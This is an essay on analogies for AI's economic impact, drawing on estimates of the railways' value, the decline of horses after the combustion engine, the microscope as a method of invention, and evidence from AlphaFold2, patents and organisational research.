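The number θ describes how sharply trade falls as shipping costs rise. If θ were 2, halving the cost of reaching a city would make that city count four times as much.

Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how farmland values rose with market access, then removed the railways from the network and recalculated. They used land values because workers and money can move to better locations but land cannot, so in an efficient market the advantage of a good location ends up in the price of its land. Without railways, farmland would have lost 60% of its value, and more canals or better roads would have prevented little of that loss. The annual return on the lost value equals 3.2% of national output. An earlier draft (Donaldson and Hornbeck 2012) put the losses at 73% and 6.3%, so the estimates changed considerably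 as they revised their calculations.

### Why a later estimate is eight times as large

Both methods assume that markets were efficient. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped this assumption in *Growth Off the Rails*. In the manufacturing censuses they used, the average county's factories spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. If another dollar's worth of cloth also costs 80 cents to make, making it adds 20 cents of value beyond that of the inputs. In an efficient market, factories would already have expanded until this gap closed. Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer that something held them back, such as difficulty in borrowing, or owners who limited production to keep prices high. The railways brought customers and materials within reach, so factories grew even though these obstacles remained.

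Most of their headline result comes from multiplying three numbers. The average gap was 0.132 of revenue. In the model, the economy without railways uses about two-thirds less labour, materials and other inputs, a fall of 1.11 in natural logarithms. Total sales were 1.6 times national output, because firms also sell to one another. The product, 0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6, is 0.234, which corresponds to a loss of about 21%. Production would also have shifted away from the counties with the largest gaps, which raises the loss to 26.7%.

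The size of the fall in inputs depends on what happens to the population. The 26.7% loss assumes that America has 66% fewer people, which is just few enough to keep the remaining workers as well off as they really were. Much of that loss therefore comes from the country having fewer people. If the population stays the same, the loss is 5.5%, but workers' welfare falls by about a third. If the population excludes only immigrants and their American-born children, the loss is 14%.

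| Estimate | What it counts | Population without railways | Loss in 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra cost of moving the same freight | Unchanged | At most 4.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) | Lower farmland values | 58% lower | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Lost production worth more than its inputs | Unchanged | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Lost production worth more than its inputs | 66% lower | 26.7% |

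Population falls almost as far in Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate as in Hornbeck and Rotemberg's, so it cannot explain the difference between 3.2% and 26.7%. The difference comes from the gap between the value of output and the cost of inputs. If that gap were zero, the new loss would be zero too, leaving only the older kinds of benefit. These are added to the new one, so with a fixed population the total is about 8%, made up of the 5.5% and a direct saving of 2.7% that Hornbeck and Rotemberg take from Fogel.

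The gap is uncertain because factories with costs that the census missed would seem to produce too little even if they did not. Hornbeck and Rotemberg tested some weaker assumptions. The loss is 16.5% if there is no gap outside manufacturing, and 20.2% if there is no gap for capital, which the census measured badly.

Saying that AI will matter as much as the railways did therefore doesn't specify how large its effect will be. The larger estimates apply only if AI expands industries that produce too little, and if those industries can find the labour, materials and capital to grow. There may be plenty of room for such growth, since Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the gap in American manufacturing at around 0.3 in 1997. But the railways drew in immigrants and opened up land, and a technology that mainly replaces workers might not increase inputs in the same way.

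Investors need to know how much of the return the railway companies kept. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the money spent on the railways returned 48% a year to the whole country, and that the companies kept about a fourteenth of this.

### Horses before and after the combustion engine

Railways replaced stagecoaches, yet the number of horses grew. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the American population of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. A train could carry wheat across the country but could not plough the field or fetch the crop from the farm. Horses did the work that steam had not speeded up, and a growing economy needed more of it.

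The internal combustion engine could do that work as well. Cars and lorries replaced horses on the streets, and tractors replaced them in the fields. By 1960 the United States had three million horses, about 86% fewer than in 1900. In England, the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was below two million by 1924. These counts do not separate the tractor's share of the decline from the car's, but they do show that the decline came late, since the horse population was still growing more than 130 years after Watt patented his engine.

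Someone who used the outside view in 1900 would have seen demand for horses rise through sixty years of new machines, and would have forecast that it would keep rising. Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine this forecaster dismissing any worry about horses as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", a play on the lump of labour fallacy. That fallacy is the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out.

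### Leontief's comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief argued that machines might displace workers as they had displaced horses. He made the argument most fully in a 1983 chapter, reproduced on the website Fabius Maximus (2015). For two centuries, he wrote, machines had taken over physical work but needed people to guide them. More complicated machines demanded more mental skill, so wages rose. Computers take over the guiding as well. Leontief concluded that a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions, and that labour would no longer be the most important factor of production.

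He also explained why lower wages would not save the jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a horse costs a dollar a day to feed and ploughs two acres a day. If a tractor ploughs an acre for 80 cents, the horse's owner can still find work for it by charging 75. Once the tractor's cost falls to 40 cents, the horse can earn at most 80 cents a day, which is less than its feed costs. Feeding it a tenth less would lower its cost to 45 cents an acre, but that would keep it in work only slightly longer as tractors got cheaper. The owner can't keep cutting the feed to match the tractor's falling cost, because the horse needs a minimum amount to live.

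Economists often reply that people can always specialise in whatever machines do least well. If a tractor ploughs ten times as fast as a horse but carts only twice as fast, it makes sense to plough with the tractor and cart with the horse, as long as tractors are scarce. Once farmers can buy another tractor that carts a load for less than the cost of the horse's feed, they have no reason to keep the horse. In the same way, people who specialise can always find work at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so a small wage might buy more than it does now. How much more depends on things that machines and people both need, such as land and energy.

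### Which replies survive

According to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a newspaper column, most economists still rejected Leontief's comparison, though their agreement was "starting to fray". They can point to several differences between workers and horses. To test whether these differences matter, suppose machines do every task more cheaply than a person earning a living wage could.

*People can retrain.* This is the main difference between displaced workers and displaced horses as long as machines do only some tasks. In Ingram's *Is AI like the slide rule*, the economist David Deming recalls that automatic exchanges put thousands of telephone operators out of work, while the number of typists and secretaries grew sixfold as the typewriter spread. Another economist, Harry Holzer, says in the same piece that the car ended the work of buggy drivers and then created enormous numbers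 of new jobs. A buggy driver could, for example, move to a car factory. But if machines are cheaper than people at every task, workers have nothing to retrain for. Leontief thought it as wrong to assume that displaced workers must find other jobs as to assume this of displaced horses.

*People will always want more, and some of what they want is human company.* Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the first half of this reply, because demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century and that did not keep horses in work. They put more weight on the second half, because people go to plays, sports matches and favourite bars partly for the human company. That half holds up, since a cheaper machine is still not a person. But riding and racing have kept horses in demand for a similar reason, and they need far fewer horses than farms once did. Nobody knows how many people such work could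 support.

*People are the customers.* A business needs buyers, but they need not be its workers. People without wages can buy things only with income from property, the state or other people, so this reply depends on the next two.

*People, unlike horses, own assets.* They own all the shares in companies, directly or through pension funds, so owners would keep an income even if nobody needed their labour. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that the poorer half of the population has generally owned no more than about 5% of all wealth. They mention Alaska's yearly dividend to residents, paid from a fund built on oil revenue ($1,884 each in 2014), as a model for sharing the income from robots.

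*People can vote.* Leontief himself made this reply in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979): "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and in a democracy they can vote. He wanted shorter working hours, with public payments to make up the lost income. In 1983 he warned that raising wages instead would only give employers another reason to buy machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people who feel ignored can also revolt. People keep the vote when machines get cheaper, but the outcome depends on what voters and governments choose.

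If machines became cheaper than people at every task, the comparison with horses would be a reasonable guide to most people's wages but a poor one to their incomes, which would depend on ownership and politics. While people can still do important tasks more cheaply, the coachman and the telephone operator are better comparisons, and the tasks that machines cannot yet do may even become more valuable, as the bottleneck formula suggests. But workers' situation before machines became cheaper at everything could look much like that of horses in 1900. The machines of the past two centuries left some of the work to people, so the rise in employment over that period is good evidence only about machines of that kind.

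### A language with one word for transport

Much of the disagreement about AI may arise because people use the word to mean different things. Ingram describes a thought experiment from *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which a language has only the word "vehicle" for every means of transport. Its speakers argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks.

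People arguing about what "vehicles" do to horses could reach opposite conclusions and both be right about the vehicle they had in mind. The number of horses rose sixfold alongside the railways, then collapsed after the tractor arrived. "AI" likewise covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, suggest the next line of code or answer customers' complaints without a clerk. These may differ from one another as much as a train differs from a tractor. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that many of the most powerful systems are very unlike humans, and that the danger lies in concentrating too much on those that imitate them. Before comparing AI with a vehicle, a forecaster has to specify which kind of AI they mean and whether it leaves some of the work to the people who do it now.

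## Microscopes and other instruments of research

Craftsmen have ground lenses for spectacles since the Middle Ages. Spectacles let people go on reading and sewing into old age, so they raised output much as the light bulb did. In the seventeenth century people also put lenses into microscopes and telescopes. These did little for daily work, but they let scientists see things nobody had seen before. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) uses these two uses of lenses to explain an *invention of a method of invention*, which is a tool or arrangement that makes research itself more productive. A research tool helps with work such as designing better engines, which engines themselves did little to help with.

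### Hybrid corn and deep learning

The economist Zvi Griliches made the idea famous in 1957 with a study of hybrid corn. A breeder fertilises corn plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each family is uniform but weak. She crosses two of these families, crosses another two, and then crosses the offspring of the two pairs. The seed from this double cross is plentiful and grows into vigorous plants. A hybrid bred for Iowa might do badly in Alabama, but a breeder in Alabama could repeat the procedure with families that suited local soil and climate. Griliches therefore called double-crossing the invention of a method of inventing. The method also took time to bring benefits, because farmers in a region gained nothing until somebody had done the breeding there.

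Many research tools only make an existing procedure cheaper. Others change how researchers work but are useful in few fields. Cockburn and colleagues give the example of the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered mouse that transformed medical research and has no obvious use in aerospace. They argue that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to make predictions from large amounts of data, could change how researchers work in a very wide range of fields. It would then be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention.

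Cockburn and colleagues counted about 96,000 scientific papers on AI from 1990 to 2015. Between 2004–06 and 2013–15, papers on learning methods rose from 258 to 600 in biology and from 231 to 516 in medicine. By 2015, nearly two-thirds of all AI papers were in fields other than computer science. These counts are good evidence that learning methods were spreading, but they don't measure whether biologists and doctors discovered more with them. Cockburn and colleagues also describe companies such as Atomwise, which used deep learning to predict which molecules might work as drugs. When they wrote, no drug found this way had reached the market.

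### Why a research tool can raise growth for longer

A labour-saving device raises growth only while people are adopting it. A new research tool can keep growth higher even after every laboratory has adopted it, because the laboratories still produce more ideas each year than they would have without it. How long growth stays higher depends on whether ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that output per hour, *A*, grows through research, and that

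growth rate = *q* × *R* / *A*,

where *R* is the number of researchers and *q* is how much each of them achieves with the tools available. The division by *A* means that ideas get harder to find, since a country with twice the output per hour needs twice the research to grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers rises by 2% a year, output per hour settles into growing by 2% a year too.

Now suppose that a new instrument doubles *q* in every field at once. Growth jumps to 4%. But output per hour then rises faster than the number of researchers, so growth slowly falls back, to about 2.7% after 35 years and 2.1% after a century. Under this assumption the instrument has a level effect. Output per hour ends up twice as high as it would have been, although only half of that gain arrives in the first 35 years.

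If ideas did not get harder to find, there would be no division by *A*, and doubling *q* with a constant number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth. Baily and colleagues write that methods of invention bring a sustained increase in growth. Either version would produce such an increase for several decades. Both versions also assume that the tool works as soon as researchers have it, which was not true of the microscope.

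### The microscope, from 1620 to germ theory

Baily and colleagues date the compound microscope, which combines two or more lenses, to 1620. In 1665 Robert Hooke of the Royal Society in London published *Micrographia*, with large engravings of a flea, a louse and other small things. He saw rows of tiny boxes in a slice of cork and called them cells. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, saw far more with a single tiny lens. In 1676 he wrote to the Royal Society about living creatures in water, some of them so small that they must have been bacteria.

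Biologists took more than 160 years to get from Hooke's boxes to the theory that all plants and animals consist of cells, which Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed in 1838 and 1839. In 1876, two hundred years after Leeuwenhoek's letter, Robert Koch showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax.

Poor lenses caused part of the delay. Glass bends blue light more than red, and the edge of a simple lens focuses light at a different point from the centre. Adding a second lens magnified the blur and coloured fringes that the first one produced. Leeuwenhoek avoided this by using only one lens, but his instruments were hard to make and to look through, and he kept his best methods secret. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant, published a way to combine lenses so that their errors largely cancelled out. Cell theory followed within ten years. But poor lenses cannot explain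 the whole delay, because the botanist Robert Brown described the nucleus of plant cells in the early 1830s with a single-lens microscope.

Biologists also had trouble seeing cells and bacteria because most of them are nearly transparent. From 1856 chemists made bright dyes from coal tar for the textile industry, and microscopists found that some of these dyes made specimens easier to see by colouring one part and leaving the rest pale. Koch needed such dyes to find the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, a discovery he announced in 1882.

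Leeuwenhoek's contemporaries could not have learned that bacteria cause disease just by seeing them clearly. Many doctors blamed bad air, and many naturalists believed that decaying matter produced tiny creatures by itself. If that were true, bacteria in a sick animal could be a result of the disease. Around 1860 Louis Pasteur showed that boiled broth stayed free of microbes as long as dust could not reach it. Koch then took bacteria from animals with anthrax, grew them outside the body for several generations, and injected them into healthy mice, which developed anthrax. He used the microscope to identify the bacteria, but he needed the experiment to show that they caused the disease.

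Leeuwenhoek had also trained no successors. By Koch's time, German universities taught microscopy in their laboratories, and firms such as Zeiss sold good, standard microscopes, so scientists could check each other's observations. Koch, a country doctor who worked at home, took his anthrax results to the botanist Ferdinand Cohn at the University of Breslau, who recognised their importance and published them.

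It is hard to say how much of the later improvement in health came from the microscope. John Snow traced an outbreak of cholera to a London water pump in 1854, mainly by finding out where the victims lived and got their water. London was building its great sewers before most doctors accepted germ theory.

Forecasters can't apply the microscope's two-hundred-year delay to AI, but the causes of that delay may have counterparts. An unreliable model is like a bad lens, and data in a form that no model can use are like an unstained specimen. Some fields solved the data problem long ago. Biologists had been publishing the shapes of proteins since the 1970s, so a program that learned from them could be useful almost at once.

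### Instruments for the senses and for reasoning

The philosopher Paul Humphreys compared computers with scientific instruments in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004). Instruments extend the senses in several ways. A microscope improves a sense people already have. Sonar turns echoes into a picture, so people can see what they would otherwise have to hear. Other instruments detect things for which people have no sense, such as magnetic fields.

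Humphreys argued that computers extend people's ability to reason with mathematics in a similar way. A meteorologist may know the equations for the movement of air but be unable to solve them by hand. A computer can calculate an approximate solution quickly enough to forecast tomorrow's weather. Which theories scientists can use depends on what they can calculate in practice, not on what a person with unlimited time could calculate in principle.

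The drawback of this help is that nobody can follow and check every step of a long calculation, a problem Humphreys called epistemic opacity. Early microscope users had a similar problem, because they could not always tell whether a shape was in the specimen or came from the lens. To check, they could look at a familiar object through the same lens, or at the same specimen through a different one. A meteorologist can compare her forecast with the next day's weather. In both cases, people learn to trust the instrument by testing its results, without understanding everything that happens inside it.

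The microscope is a limited guide to AI because the two supply different things. A microscope supplies new observations, which a person must interpret. A generative model can suggest a hypothesis, design an experiment and interpret the results, but by itself it works only from data that people or instruments have already collected. Even when an astronomer uses a model to sharpen a blurred picture of a distant galaxy, the added detail is an estimate based on other pictures.

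An estimate can still be a discovery, as Leverrier and Adams's calculation of Neptune's position was, but somebody had to point a telescope there to confirm it. According to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, new ways of seeing nature lie behind major discoveries throughout history, so AI will have to extend what scientists can sense and test as well as how they think. Until it does, experiments and observations will limit progress, and AI will help most where scientists already have plenty of data or can test an idea cheaply. A model that controls laboratory equipment might also speed up data collection, but the equipment would still make the observations.

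### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily and colleagues consider which of these three inventions generative AI resembles. They first check whether it is a general-purpose technology like the dynamo, meaning that it is widely used, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. To count as a microscope, it must make research more efficient through better observation, analysis, communication or organisation.

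They find that the strongest evidence for comparing AI to the dynamo is its continuing improvement. Better methods halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, and the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by 24% a year from 2007 to 2024. AI has also led to further inventions, such as assistants for programmers and software that connects models to robots. Wide use was the hardest criterion to meet, since only about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau in 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services.

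They give examples of all four kinds of improvement for the microscope. Generative models help observation by filling in missing parts of images, and help analysis by finding attitudes and biases in large collections of text. Scientists also use them to draft papers and grant applications. Computer copies of physical systems, known as digital twins, may let research groups manage with fewer facilities.

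The evidence that researchers have adopted AI is indirect. Life, physical and social scientists make up 0.9% of American workers, but the kinds of tasks they do accounted for 6.4% of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI system. From 2023, about 60 listed companies each quarter mentioned AI and research together in their calls with investors. AI patents also increased. None of these figures measures whether research has become more productive. AI patents come from research *about* AI, executives have reasons to mention AI to investors, and scientific discovery tasks made up only 0.9% of all requests to Claude.

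Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope, and they expect it to raise output per hour noticeably. They are much less sure how large the gain will be or when it will come. Firms may take decades to make the complementary investments, and they may build too many data centres, as investors once built too many railways. A scientist who saves time by using AI to draft a paper may lose that time checking the draft.

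Baily and colleagues are also cautious about programs that carry out whole research projects. The developers of The AI Scientist, an early example, reported that it could write a publishable paper for as little as $15. When other researchers tested it in 2025, five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Early versions of Baily and colleagues' paper cited a 2024 study by Toner-Rodgers, which claimed that AI greatly sped up discovery in materials science. They removed the citation after his university and prominent researchers questioned the study's veracity, and they asked for credible evidence in its place.

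### What happened when AI predicted the shapes of proteins

The best evidence so far comes from biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost about $100,000. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of shapes predicted by its program AlphaFold2, for free. The effects of AlphaFold2 are easier to identify than those of most other AI tools because its job is more clearly defined and it became available more suddenly.

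Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that biologists kept publishing experimental protein structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold2 appeared, although it might have replaced those experiments. Biologists used its predictions as a starting point for working out a protein's structure from experimental data. Previously, they had needed the known structure of a similar protein. This fits the idea that AI helps with interpretation while experiments still supply the observations. But Hill and Stein warn that biologists who have spent their careers learning to do these experiments may simply prefer to continue, and that better models could replace the experiments later.

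They then looked at research that uses the shapes. Only 8% of the 570,000 proteins in their sample had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. The predictions added little for those proteins, so they serve as a comparison group. After the release, basic research on the other 92% rose by 15 to 40% relative to that group. Many of these proteins had been neglected for practical reasons. Some were unsuitable for the experimental methods, and there may not have been enough structural biologists to study the rest, as Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* explains.

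This comparison can't show how much total research increased. If biologists had only moved from familiar proteins to neglected ones, the difference between the groups would also have grown. The result is strong evidence that AI changed what biologists studied but weaker evidence that they discovered more overall.

In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu compared structural biologists with other life scientists and also found no change in the number of papers the structural biologists published. But citations to their new projects rose by 10%, so the work may have become more useful to others.

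Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so many people hoped that AlphaFold2 would speed up drug development. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether molecules attach to particular proteins, which is one of the first steps towards a drug. They found no shift towards the proteins whose structures were newly predicted in the first three years. The estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. But the result is what one would expect if AlphaFold2 removed one bottleneck without speeding up the next step, in which biologists must find out what a protein does before anyone can try to treat a disease by targeting it.

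Innovation Growth Lab (2025) studied five million publications to measure the effects of AlphaFold2, and reports that robust evidence of AI's effects on science as a whole is limited. Proteins may be an unusually favourable case because AlphaFold2 was trained on decades of carefully checked experimental results.

### Patents and company research

In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu followed 2,600 listed companies and the American patents those companies filed from 2011 to 2021. They used records of installed software to find when each company began using an AI product, then compared new adopters with companies that had not yet adopted AI. Three years after adoption, adopters filed about 19% more patents than the comparison companies, and other inventors cited their patents more often.

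Companies that were about to become more inventive might also have been more likely to adopt AI. Acharya and colleagues found no difference in trends before adoption, and their results held when they used companies' earlier hiring links with universities strong in AI to predict adoption. These checks make a causal effect more plausible. But adopters also spent more on research and hired more inventors, so not all of the extra patents are evidence of more productive research. The study covers the machine learning of the 2010s and not later chatbots such as ChatGPT.

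In *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, Morse and Nain (2026) looked for AI inside other inventions by searching for patents outside information technology that cite an AI patent. One example is a microsurgery device that enlarges the area a surgeon needs to see and builds on earlier patents for recognising faces. In the last two years of their data, about 10% of American companies' patents outside information technology cited an AI patent. Companies with more of these patents later had faster growth in output, profits and employment, but Morse and Nain found no significant effect on productivity.

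Acharya and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that productivity rose by almost 9% in companies that adopted AI, relative to those that did not. Part of this gap arose because productivity fell at the other companies, perhaps because they lost business to the adopters. The two studies also measure different things. A company may use AI to find a new alloy that contains no AI, or use ordinary methods to invent a surgical device that contains AI. AI is a method of invention only in the case of the alloy. The device is a further invention that builds on AI, like those prompted by the dynamo, so Morse and Nain's results are more relevant to AI as a general-purpose technology.

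### More papers on fewer topics

A research tool can also change what scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The difference remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious or well-funded scientists may still have been more likely to take up AI. Teams that used AI also had 31% fewer junior members, so junior scientists may lose some of the work that teaches them the job.

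Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the spread of equal-sized samples of papers that did and did not use AI. The AI papers covered a range about 4.6% narrower. Papers that built on the same AI study also engaged with one another 22% less. The researchers think this happens because scientists who use AI move towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

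The opposite happened in protein research. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release of AlphaFold2. Both findings can be right. Most scientists who use AI have to supply their own data, so they have a reason to work where data are abundant. AlphaFold2 gave biologists information about proteins they knew almost nothing about, so for them it worked more like a microscope.

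## Firms, laboratories and other organisations

Even Robert Koch, who worked alone at home, depended on other people's lenses, dyes and advice. Companies and laboratories make this cooperation permanent. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Some writers therefore think organisations are a better guide to AI than any machine. Others reply that a company can never be much cleverer than the people in it.

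### How a group can do more than its members

The simplest way for a group to do more than one person is to work in parallel. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. Each session still takes an hour, so the group finishes more work a day but no single piece sooner. Working in parallel also requires that the parts of the work don't depend on one another, so a hundred people can play a hundred games of chess at once but can't finish one game faster by taking a move each.

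Groups also gain from specialisation. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one doctor could learn to treat. Its members learn faster too, because being taught a procedure usually takes less time than working it out alone.

When people estimate something separately, their errors partly cancel. Suppose that people guess the weight of an ox, and that a typical guess is 40 kg out. If their errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses is typically out by 40/√*n*, or 4 kg for a hundred people. But people often share a mistake, perhaps because they all learned from the same butcher. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then

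typical error of the average = 40 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With ρ = 0.25, the average of a hundred guesses is out by about 20 kg, and a million more guesses would hardly improve it.

People can check one another's proposals. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which the psychologist Shaw gave puzzles to individuals and to groups of four. The groups solved them much more often. On the last two puzzles, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Nearly any suggestion for an unsolved puzzle is wrong, so this is weak evidence of good judgement, but it shows that people caught errors the proposer had missed.

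Checking also lets a group keep the best of many ideas. Suppose, using invented figures, that the quality of each person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten ideas averages about 115, the best of a hundred about 125 and the best of a thousand about 132, so each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before. Somebody must also recognise the best idea, just as Ashby's amplifier needed a selector.

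### What coordination costs

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible channels of communication, because each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten people have 45 possible channels and a hundred have 4,950.

Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week, and that each pair has to spend half an hour of it talking. The time left for other work is *n* × (40 − 0.5 × (*n* − 1)) hours:

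| People | Channels | Hours left for other work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 630 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 40 |

Past about forty people, each new member takes up more of the team's time than they add, and a team of eighty gets only as much done as one person working alone. Frederick Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, made a similar observation: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

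Real organisations reduce the number of communication channels by limiting who talks to whom. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the ten team leaders talk across teams, the number of channels falls from 4,950 to 495. But a leader who speaks for ten people has to leave things out, and everyone waits if the leader is away. A hierarchy therefore saves time on communication but leaves most people with only part of the organisation's information.

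### What groups of people achieve in experiments

Most of the experiments in AI Impacts' incomplete survey found that groups did better than individuals. In 1938, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952, groups of four did no better at twenty questions than pairs. Even when a group does better, it may use more working hours in total. Four people who solve a puzzle in half the time one person takes use twice as many working hours.

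Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The tasks were visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiations and a game of draughts against a computer. A group's success depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average intelligence or the intelligence of the cleverest member.

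Other psychologists disputed this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar tests and found that members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. That year Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson also reanalysed the earlier data and found little support for a single general ability. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies and again found a general ability, and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The dispute is about why some groups do better than others, and doesn't settle how far a good group can exceed its best member.

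Studies of expertise are more useful for that question. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) review earlier research which found that human teams usually beat their average member, and reliably match their best one if told who that is. On the kind of problem they studied, which has a demonstrably correct answer, the difficulty for people is finding out whom to believe.

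Groups do worst when each member knows something the others don't. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) used a standard test of this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. A group must choose one of three places to shelter from a flood. Everyone knows that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to one of them, a hill, which makes it look like a bad choice. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the second place, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. Two others know the facts that rule out the tunnel to the third. If they put these facts together, they choose the hill.

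People chose correctly 60% of the time when they had all the facts. When the facts were divided among them, they chose correctly 12.5% of the time before talking and 38.5% afterwards, so discussion closed only about half of the gap.

### Management in Indian textile mills

Better organisation can raise output without any new machines. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in large textile firms near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Consultants examined every plant in the trial for a month. In plants chosen at random, they then spent another four months helping managers introduce ordinary practices, such as recording why cloth was faulty, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks.

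Productivity in those plants rose by 17% in the first year, compared with the others. The exact figure is uncertain because the trial involved only seventeen firms, but the random choice makes it unlikely that better firms had selected themselves. Bloom and colleagues found that many owners had not known about the practices or had doubted they would be profitable. When the researchers returned years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices but were still better managed than the comparison group.

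Economists call management a technology because, like a machine, it raises the output that a firm gets from the same inputs. But it spreads differently from a machine. Textile firms didn't need a patent licence to record why cloth was faulty, yet firms a few miles apart used very different methods for years. The same could happen with AI if all firms can buy the same program but only some learn to organise work around it.

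### The industrial laboratory

Companies also had to learn how to organise invention. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues traced this change using about 1.6 million American patents in *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024), later published in *Research Policy*. They scanned half a million pages of patent yearbooks and linked the inventors to census records and surveys of company laboratories.

In the nineteenth century, most American inventors were craftsmen who worked alone or with relatives, and many sold their patents to firms. In 1885 the head of American Bell's patent department wrote that employing professional inventors "never will pay commercially", but German dye companies such as BASF and Hoechst already employed them. These companies had copied the university chemistry laboratory, where trained scientists worked together on planned experiments.

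American companies followed in large numbers only in the 1920s. By then they were big enough to apply an improvement to a huge volume of production, and they could hire from a larger pool of graduates. They had also learned from the British blockade of Germany during the First World War how much they depended on German chemicals. Hartog and colleagues call most of these changes enabling conditions and don't claim to know what set off the boom.

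In the early 1920s, inventors abruptly began to work in teams, with colleagues replacing brothers and sons as collaborators. Research inside firms and laboratories accounts for almost all of the growth in teamwork up to 1945. Laboratory teams worked together repeatedly and over long distances, and they produced a disproportionate number of the patents that combined technologies in radically new ways. By 1945 engineers were 0.7% of the population but received a quarter of all patents, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe*, an account from the institute of one of the researchers. Women and immigrants had a much smaller share in the new system than in the old one.

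Hartog and colleagues attribute the rise of the laboratory to the growth of knowledge. As total knowledge grows, each person can master a smaller share of it, so an invention that combines several parts needs several specialists. The laboratory made it easier to bring them together. On this account the laboratory, like the microscope, was an invention of a method of invention, although it consisted mostly of contracts, buildings and habits.

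The evidence is limited because a new combination of technologies is not necessarily useful, and companies that built laboratories may also have hired people who would have invented a great deal anywhere. The laboratory's advantage also did not last. After the 1970s, teams in firms produced patents that were less novel than those of teams outside firms. The laboratory's timing resembles the electric motor's, since about forty years passed between the German examples and the American boom, even though American companies could have read about the idea at any time.

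### Large models as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that organisations are the right comparison for AI. They class language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people to use information that others have gathered. They reject the idea that a language model is an intelligent agent in the making.

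A market condenses information into prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing about the closure. A bureaucracy condenses information into forms, so an official can decide on a pension from a date of birth and a record of payments without meeting the applicant. Both methods are useful because they leave out nearly everything about the mine or the applicant. A language model can be seen as condensing an enormous amount of human writing so that one person can draw on it by asking a question.

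The comparison raises questions that a comparison with engines would miss, such as whose writing went into the model, what the summary leaves out, and who earns money from it. People can also look at how societies dealt with earlier technologies of this kind. Cheap printing, for example, spread errors as well as knowledge, and publishers, editors and libraries helped to sort one from the other.

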